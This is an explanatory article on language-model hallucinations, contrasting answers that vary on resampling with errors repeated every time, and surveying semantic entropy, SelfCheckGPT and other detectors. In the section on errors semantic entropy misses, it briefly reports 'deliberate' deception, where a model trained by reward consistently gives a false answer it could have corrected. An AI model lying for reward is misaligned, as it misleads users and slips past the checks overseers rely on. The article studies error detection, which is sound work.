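# Arbitrary confabulation and consistent error in language models

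## How a language model answers a question, and what asking again reveals

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to continue a user's question with an answer. Some answers are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

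Researchers define hallucination differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that "I am not sure, but maybe 1912" should not count as a hallucination even when 1912 is wrong, because it warns the reader. They reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as an error stated with confidence. That stricter definition, a falsehood that the model presents as fact, is the useful one here.

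Put the same question to the same model several times and hallucinations start to look different from one another. Some change with every attempt: one false date, then another. These are arbitrary confabulations. The name follows the machine-learning group OATML at the University of Oxford, whose key test in OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* is whether a new random seed brings a new answer. Other wrong answers come back with the same meaning however often anyone asks, and these are consistent errors. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in a nearly opposite sense, for an error that no rewording of the question corrects. Unless their scheme is under discussion, the word has the Oxford meaning.)

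The difference between changing and repeated wrong answers raises two questions. The first is whether changing answers mean that the model lacks a fact, and whether a repeated answer means that it learned a falsehood in training. The second is whether the pattern helps distinguish a capability failure from an alignment failure. In a capability failure, the model could not have done what people wanted. In an alignment failure, it could have, but training left it disposed to do something else.

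### Token probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model computes each token's probability of coming next, for every token in its vocabulary. Other software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. It usually picks by sampling, a random draw in which a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten.

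A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. Low temperatures sharpen the probabilities and high ones flatten them, as tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) explains. In symbols, a temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ by

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls to zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Always taking the most probable next token produces the greedy answer. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), most work on error detection evaluates this answer because it reflects the model's best choice and is easy to reproduce.

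"Best choice" needs a small caveat, because the greedy answer need not be the most probable answer as a whole. The probability of a full answer $w_1, w_2, \dots$ to a question $q$ is a product over its tokens:

$$p(w_1, w_2, \dots \mid q) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

A model answering with a date might give the day "03" a probability of 0.12 and the day "01" a probability of 0.10. After "03", the months are almost equally likely, and the most likely has a probability of 0.1. After "01", January has a probability of 0.5. The greedy answer therefore starts with "03" and has an overall probability of about 1%, while 1 January has 5%.

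A model has a distribution of possible answers to every question, and a chat window shows one draw from it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that pretraining fits a whole conditional distribution, including rare patterns, and that the output depends on the prompt and the decoding settings, so a model does not return "the average of the internet", as is popularly believed. The simplest way for an outsider to see this distribution is resampling, which means asking the same model the same question several times with randomness switched on.

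Setting the temperature to zero does not remove quite all the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces what remains to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model selects, and therefore the rest of the answer.

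Some newer models no longer let users change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's model now ignores, and a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message according to which only the default value of 1 is allowed. Users can still resample such a model, but they can't set the temperature to zero to get the greedy answer.

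### Two wrong answers, asked again

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give the day and month, and only if it knew. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong (the real date is in autumn), and no two agree. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, also gave three different wrong answers.

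The probability behind such answers is spread thinly over many dates. If a model spread it evenly over the year, each date would get 1/365, or 0.27%, and two samples would match about once in 365 tries. The real distribution is probably less even (1 January looks like a default), but three attempts gave three different dates, so it is unlikely that any one wrong date has most of the probability.

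*Judging by the Cover* (2026), a work on cleaning up tests of truthfulness, uses several popular misconceptions: ostriches bury their heads in the sand, carrots dramatically improve night vision, and the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Suppose a model puts 98% of its probability, added up over all possible wordings, on the claim about the Great Wall. If someone asks it ten times, there is about an 82% chance that all ten answers will repeat the myth, though their phrasing will vary.

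That model is invented, but real models show similar behavior. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out myths and misconceptions. One of them asks which company makes the objectively best razor, and *DISCO* (2025) reports that models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each TruthfulQA question and measured semantic entropy, which tracks how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The mean for wrong answers was 0.115. A score of zero means that all five answers share one meaning, and five equally weighted meanings would score about 1.6, so the wrong answers varied little in meaning between samples.

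Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by overlapping words. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group, right or wrong. The exact share is uncertain because it varies with the method. A different way of grouping gave 79%, and on a subset of 50 questions the share fell from 32% to 8% when answers could run to 200 tokens instead of 40. Still, on a fair number of questions, the model gives the same answer when asked again.

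Plenty of errors sit between the birthday and the Great Wall. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 every time. (There is one.) A measure from Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, puts all three on one scale. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, then

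$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples coincide. The three birthdays score 0. Ten repetitions of the Great Wall myth score 1. The letter count scores somewhere from 0.44 to 0.80, depending on how the ten answers split between 2 and 3.

Althoubi used the measure to compare Qwen3 with itself. This open-weight model can answer with or without first writing out a chain of reasoning, using the same parameters. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smaller of two versions scored 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.509 with it on, and the score rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Whether an error repeats therefore depends partly on how someone runs the model, so a label like "consistent error" should include the settings used.

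It also needs a number of samples. Under Tan and colleagues' strict rule, an error is consistent only if the greedy answer and 15 further samples, at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same. Even if 15 samples match, other answers could still have up to 18% of the probability, at 95% confidence. With ten matching samples, they could have up to 26%. Correct answers can also be consistent, so agreement alone cannot separate a myth from a fact. For example, a model asked ten times for Einstein's birthday will very likely give the correct date each time.

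### Where the probabilities come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. OpenAI points out that statements in this text aren't labeled true or false, so the model can learn only from what people tend to write. Well-known facts such as Einstein's birthday appear many times, but a myth can appear just as often. A private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never, and the model can't work it out from patterns in the other data.

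Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, mainly fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. A model that has only been pretrained may continue "What is the capital of France?" with another quiz question. Post-training makes "Paris" the likely continuation. Developers often use it to reduce hallucinations too, and Kalai and colleagues say it removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

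Calibration is the match between how probable a model makes its answers and how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Models fresh from pretraining are often well calibrated, and post-trained ones may be less so. A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. A model with no information about a birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives every date a probability of 1/365, but a date sampled from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

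Abstaining, or saying "I don't know", would help in that case. Models vary widely in how often they do this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its gpt-5-thinking-mini model abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The older model had slightly more right answers, 24% against 22%, so a scoreboard that counts only right answers would rank it higher. Such a scoreboard rewards guessing, because even a random date has a small chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of grading for much of the guessing that remains after post-training.

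### Scoring a test for errors

Models abstain too rarely, so researchers build detectors that score how suspect each answer is. One such score comes from resampling, where more disagreement among the samples makes the answer more suspect. Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and two right answers score 0.4 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

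When the set of right answers is fixed, a detector's AUROC on a mix of two kinds of wrong answer is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector that scores 0.9 on errors like the birthday and 0.5 on errors like the Great Wall therefore scores 0.7 on a test where both are equally common. It detects the first kind well and the second no better than chance, but the combined score makes it look mediocre. A test with more questions about obscure birthdays would give the same detector a higher score.

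Detectors can also use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. To build a detector of this kind, called a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the activations. Tan and colleagues train a small neural network on the activations at the last token. A probe can score a new answer without resampling, but it needs access to the model's internals. It may also learn quirks of its training questions, so Tan and colleagues also test theirs on a different dataset. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy computed from five samples.

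## Arbitrary confabulation and how semantic entropy detects it

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* as a general measure of how unsure a language model is about an answer. In June 2024 they and Jannik Kossen, all at OATML, published a revised version in *Nature* as a test specifically for arbitrary confabulation.

### A wrong answer that is also arbitrary

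The *Nature* paper defines confabulations as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, the number used to start random sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes confabulate KRAS G12D.

Other questions produce a wider scatter. OATML asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does. One answer had it regulating cell growth through the mTOR pathway. Others gave it a role in the cell's skeleton, in the recombination of chromosomes and in the breakdown of fats. (The reference answer is that it transports lipids, so the last of these is at least in the right area.)

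OATML separated these errors from others because similar false answers can have different causes. A single "KRAS G12D" might be a chance result of sampling, or it might be a mistake that the model learned from its training text and would repeat every time. More samples would help to tell these apart. The remedies also differ, because a system can decline to answer or look the fact up when its answers vary, but a mistake that the model always repeats produces no variation to detect.

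The definition concerns only how the answers vary. The *Nature* paper also attributes confabulations to a lack of knowledge, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* includes that cause in the word's meaning. This causal claim needs its own evidence, since an ambiguous question can also make answers vary.

### Why the wording misleads

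Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

Entropy computed over the wording of answers can overstate a model's uncertainty, because it treats two phrasings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now names the same city 90% of the time. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

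Full sentences make this worse because there are more ways to phrase them. In one of OATML's examples, the model always assigned refineries and mills to the industrial sector of construction but worded the sentence differently each time. Entropy over wordings wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

### How the calculation works

OATML first samples ten answers at a temperature of 1. It also samples one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treats it as the model's best answer, and grades it as right or wrong.

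Next, a program uses entailment to group the ten answers by meaning. Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is true. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. The word "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so the program includes the question with each answer when it checks entailment.

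The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If nothing matches, the answer starts a new group. One member is enough because if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

A second language model judges the entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained for this task, and compared its decisions with 300 labels they had assigned by hand. DeBERTa was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. For sentence-length answers in the 2024 paper, OATML chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with human raters.

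The program then adds up the probabilities within each group. If $P(s \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $s$ to question $q$, the probability of a meaning $c$ is

$$P(c \mid q) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid q).$$

There is a complication here. A sentence's probability is a product over its tokens, so long sentences come out less probable than short ones merely because they are long. OATML compensates by replacing each product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a step that it admits has little theoretical justification. After this the group totals may not add up to 1, so the program divides each of them by their sum. If $P_i$ is the resulting share of group $i$, the semantic entropy is

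$$\mathrm{SE}(q) = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i.$$

The 2023 version took a plain average of the logarithms instead of weighting each one by its probability. According to OATML, weighting them worked much better in practice.

### Ten answers, worked through

Developers don't always give users access to token probabilities, so OATML also proposed a discrete version that uses the fraction of samples in each group as $P_i$ and needs only the text of the answers. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities when OATML ran its experiments, and in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate for the methods that work on tokens.

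Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened. Four answers give 1912, three give 1921, two give 1908 and one gives 1931. These fractions of the answers, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each contribute one term to the entropy sum. The table compares this case with two others.

| Sizes of the groups | Terms of the sum | Semantic entropy (nats) | Entropy over wordings, if all ten sentences differ |
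|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.28 | 2.30 |
| 9, 1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

Raising $e$ to the power of each semantic entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally common meanings. The bridge answers come to about 3.6 meanings ($e^{1.28}$), and the other two cases come to about 1.4 and exactly 1. Entropy over wordings is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, in every row, so it can't distinguish scattered answers from unanimous ones.

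The correct year appears nowhere in the calculation. Nine answers against one score 0.33 whether the nine are right or wrong.

With ten samples, the discrete score also cannot exceed 2.30 nats. A model that spread a birthday evenly over 365 dates would have a true entropy of 5.90 nats, but ten samples would miss at least 355 of those dates. A score of 2.30 would still be enough to flag the birthday as doubtful. *SENECA* (2026) develops better estimates of entropy from small samples.

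### Mistakes in the grouping

Semantic entropy is reliable only if the answers are grouped correctly by meaning. When OATML asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way entailment test put them in separate groups. If one answer in three gives only the year, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.64 instead of 0, which makes a good answer look suspect.

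The system can also make the opposite mistake and group answers that differ in meaning, which hides a disagreement. When the question was what encephalitis inflames, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. Only "brain" is right here, though the difference would do no harm in many conversations. If a model gave each answer five times out of ten, the semantic entropy would be 0 when it should be 0.69. OATML recommends that anyone who uses the method in a product look at real examples from that product.

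Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, replace the entailment test with distances. Their program turns each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clusters the lists that lie close together. One real answer represents each cluster, and a person can inspect it. They report detection scores competitive with those of the original method, on older models such as LLaMA 2. However, their method needs two thresholds, which they tuned for every pairing of model and dataset using questions with known answers, and the original method doesn't need such questions.

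### Checking a whole paragraph

A biography contains many claims, and two versions may agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating it sentence by sentence doesn't help much, because the next sentence might be about the person's family in one sample and their profession in another. That difference shows only that the order of topics varies.

For text of this length, OATML has a language model split the paragraph into separate factual claims and write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. The original model answers each question three times. The program computes the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, then averages over the six questions. Checking each claim therefore requires generating 18 new answers as well as the six questions.

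OATML loosened the grouping rule for this purpose. Two answers count as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998". GPT-4 also refused to answer fairly often, so the program sets the entropy to its maximum when more than half of the answers contain a word such as "unknown".

The test used 21 biographies written by GPT-4 about people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. They contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The discrete score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a version of that question in which GPT-4 first saw a list of alternative answers, though that version did slightly better once the system rejected the most suspect 20% of claims. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from questions that didn't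 address the main point of the claim. With only 21 people and one model, the test shows little more than that the idea can work on paragraphs.

### SelfCheckGPT and majority voting

Semantic entropy is one of several self-consistency checks, which rate an answer as more reliable when other samples agree with it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had already built one for long passages. They illustrate the idea with unfinished sentences. A model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a" because Messi appears many times in its training text. Many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so the one the model produces will probably be false.

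SelfCheckGPT takes the response that a user received, samples up to 20 others to the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the response against all of them. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of checking:

- measuring how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample;
- generating multiple-choice questions from the response and seeing whether the samples lead to the same answers;
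- counting how rarely the sentence's words appear in the samples;
- using an entailment model to look for contradictions;
- asking a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

The last of these worked best. The sentence's score is the average over the samples, counting each "no" as 1 and each "yes" as 0.

Unlike semantic entropy, this score applies to a particular statement. In the bridge example, the question has a semantic entropy of 1.28 whichever year the user sees. With SelfCheckGPT, a response that gives 1912 scores 0.6 because four in ten samples support it, while a response that gives 1931 scores 0.9.

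Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. They labelled 1,908 sentences by hand and found 73% of them at least partly false. They scored each version of the method by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing would score 73, the percentage of false sentences. The version that asks a language model scored 93.4 and the version that uses an entailment model scored 92.5, while the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.5. More samples helped, but with diminishing returns. For ranking whole passages, four samples did nearly as well as 20.

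Majority voting uses agreement among sampled answers to choose an answer rather than to score one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its solution gave 74.1%, so simple counting worked about as well as weighting, much as it does in the discrete version of semantic entropy.

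A vote can find the right answer even when most samples are wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each. In 40 samples, the right answer gets 12 votes on average and each wrong answer gets 4. But if a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.7, it gets 28 votes on average, and taking more samples makes it more likely to win.

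All of these methods therefore assume that right answers agree with one another more than wrong answers do. Wang and colleagues hypothesize this about reasoning, and Manakul and colleagues about facts. Kuhn and colleagues tested it directly with OPT, a family of open models from Meta. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

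The premise held less well on CoQA, where the ten sampled answers had an average of 1.77 distinct meanings on wrongly answered questions and 1.27 on correctly answered ones. Since each set of samples has at least one meaning, an average of 1.77 implies that all ten samples meant the same thing on at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions.

### How well semantic entropy detects errors

In the 2023 experiments, semantic entropy with the largest OPT model (30 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings scored 0.79 and 0.66, so much of the benefit on trivia came from grouping answers by meaning. The method worked best at a temperature of 0.5, because higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. In 2024, OATML found the details of sampling less important and used a temperature of 1.

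The 2024 study tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. OATML took 400 test questions from each and withheld the passages that normally come with some of them, because with the passages the models would have made too few mistakes to study.

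Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its main answer was true, after showing it its own sampled answers, scored 0.698. A simple probe trained on the model's final activations scored 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

These scores cover every kind of wrong answer, including repeated errors, which the method cannot detect. OATML therefore treats 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. OATML also draws the stronger conclusion that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because the probe could in principle detect repeated errors too and still scored lower. This conclusion depends on the probe being a good one.

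Later results cast doubt on that assumption. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers. The table gives AUROCs for question answering, averaged over up to eight datasets. Perplexity here measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were under the model, and SAPLMA is a probe.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
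| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Here the probe beats semantic entropy on all four models, and so does perplexity, which needs no extra samples. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.790, because Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and used datasets that include multiple-choice questions, questions about a supplied passage, and TruthfulQA, which covers popular myths. Any of these differences could lower the score, and the averages don't show which did.

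Semantic entropy still does well on trivia with some recent models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.84 for Qwen3 4B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. On medical questions, the AUROCs for the same models were between 0.65 and 0.70.

Even the same model and dataset can give very different results. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) also tested Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy scored 0.69, while a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.84. But the model answered just 6% of the 200 questions correctly, compared with 64% in the other test. With only a dozen correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for semantic entropy ran from 0.50 to 0.86, so the result is largely inconclusive.

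Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, on eight datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy scored between 0.53 and 0.65, and perplexity scored higher on all eight datasets. In their tables for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, the discrete version of semantic entropy, which users can compute without access to token probabilities, scored higher than the standard version in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than the margin of error.

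Most of these recent tests use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. For small models, I think semantic entropy helps detect errors, more on trivia than on other tasks, but it no longer clearly outperforms methods that need less compute.

### The cost of asking again

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. The extra computation goes to generating more samples, of which OATML considers five to be plenty, and to grouping them. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison runs in both directions. Using a small entailment model reduces the computation needed for grouping.

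Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how well uncertainty can be measured from a single answer. Villani and colleagues propose a score that combines the average and the highest uncertainty over the tokens of one answer. Across 80 pairings of model and dataset, its ranking did not differ significantly from that of semantic entropy. But they calibrated and evaluated the score on the same answers, so it may do worse on new ones.

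Another shortcut is to train a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) lists this among the extensions of the semantic entropy method. Results conflict on whether the probe matches the full calculation. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports 0.72 for the probe and 0.88 for the full calculation. In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, the probe tied with the full calculation on Llama 3.2 3B and beat it on the other three models.

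### Errors that semantic entropy won't catch

Taking more samples doesn't help if they all contain the same mistake. Farquhar said in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* paper, that "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." OATML lists three kinds of error that the method does not cover.

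One is an error the model learned in training, either a false claim, such as the myth about the Great Wall, or a faulty way of reasoning.

Another comes from training that doesn't carry over to a new setting. A model that has seen mostly American documents might read 03/04 as 4 March in a British letter. It could make that mistake every time, although the rule it applies was correct for the documents it learned from.

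OATML calls the remaining kind "deliberate" deception (its quotation marks). The *Nature* paper describes it as cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. If training has rewarded a particular false answer, the model may give that answer consistently, even if it could have given the right one.

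## Errors the model repeats, and why resampling misses them

Self-consistency checks fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so their value depends on how often unanimous answers are wrong. That rate varies widely between question sets.

### When agreement is good evidence

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested several OpenAI models on questions from SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, took the most frequent answer, and compared its frequency with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. In o1-preview, a reasoning model, the two were roughly equal, so answers that came back 80 times out of 100 would be right about 80% of the time.

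SimpleQA is a hard test of whether agreement between repeated answers indicates accuracy, because it includes only questions for which at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Agreement was still informative about accuracy. When Wei and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran a similar test more than 650 times, on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They drew 50 samples per question and grouped them by meaning. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

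Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration by how pretraining works. Suppose that on some class of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make improvements that are easy to learn. This one is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question. It usually can't if it must first work through a long calculation, and the models were indeed poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is available. The rest of the argument is a conjecture that their experiments support.

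Even a perfectly calibrated model makes consistent errors. If its most likely answer has a probability of 95% on each of 1,000 questions, 50 of those answers are wrong, and the model repeats each wrong answer in about 19 out of 20 samples.

On harder questions, agreement between samples can be a much weaker sign that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Agreement rose with accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

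The full GPT-4.1 model gave the most consistent answers, but this consistency did not make it more accurate. On 77% of its GPQA results, at least 40 of the 50 samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of its results, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. Ding saw the same overconfidence in an exploratory check on three Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.7.

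The multiple-choice format probably explains some of the difference from SimpleQA. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and most of the samples can land on a single tempting one. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement also came from an option's position in the list.

### A category without a natural edge

Tan and colleagues draw 15 samples and classify an error as inconsistent if even one sample doesn't match the greedy answer. They use Llama 3.1 70B to check the greedy answer against a reference answer, and an entailment test, as in semantic entropy, to check whether the samples match the greedy answer.

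If each sample independently gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ samples give it is

$$P(\text{all agree}) = p^k.$$

The table shows how this chance depends on $p$ and on the number of samples.

| Probability of the wrong answer | 5 samples all agree | 15 samples all agree | 50 samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.5% |
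| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 61% |

No value of $p$ cleanly separates varying errors from repeated ones. With 15 samples, an error with $p = 0.95$ gets the label "consistent" in slightly under half of all attempts. It usually gets the label with five samples and rarely with 50.

A lower sampling temperature can also make a model repeat an error more often. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.80 at a temperature of 1. Fifteen samples will then all be wrong 3.5% of the time. At the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used, the probability of the wrong token rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples are wrong 40% of the time.

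This arithmetic treats samples as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how well this assumption explains real agreement. They collected sets of samples in which the most common answer was wrong and measured what share of the samples gave it. Then they simulated new sets by drawing answers independently, based on how often the model gave each answer in other sets of samples for the same question. If the simulation reproduces all the agreement, the ratio of simulated to observed agreement is 1.

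The ratio was about 1 on both GPQA and AIME for five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. When these models give the same wrong answer to a question every time, that answer seems simply to have nearly all the probability.

In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the ratio was lower, at 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. But the people who collected that data each wrote their own prompts, so preferences estimated from one person's samples may not hold for another's. Zhang and colleagues found that letting preferences differ between sets more than accounted for the gap. They can't separate the model's effect from the effect of how people collected the data.

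The label "consistent error" therefore refers to the top of a continuous scale. The label is still useful because an error at 0.99 needs a different remedy from one at 0.30.

### Bigger models repeat about as many errors

Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine post-trained models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell markedly, while consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

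As a result, repeated errors make up a larger share of a bigger model's errors. Suppose that on 1,000 questions a small model makes 300 varying errors and 50 repeated ones, while a large model makes 100 varying errors and 50 repeated ones. The share of repeated errors rises from one in seven to one in three, although their number stays the same.

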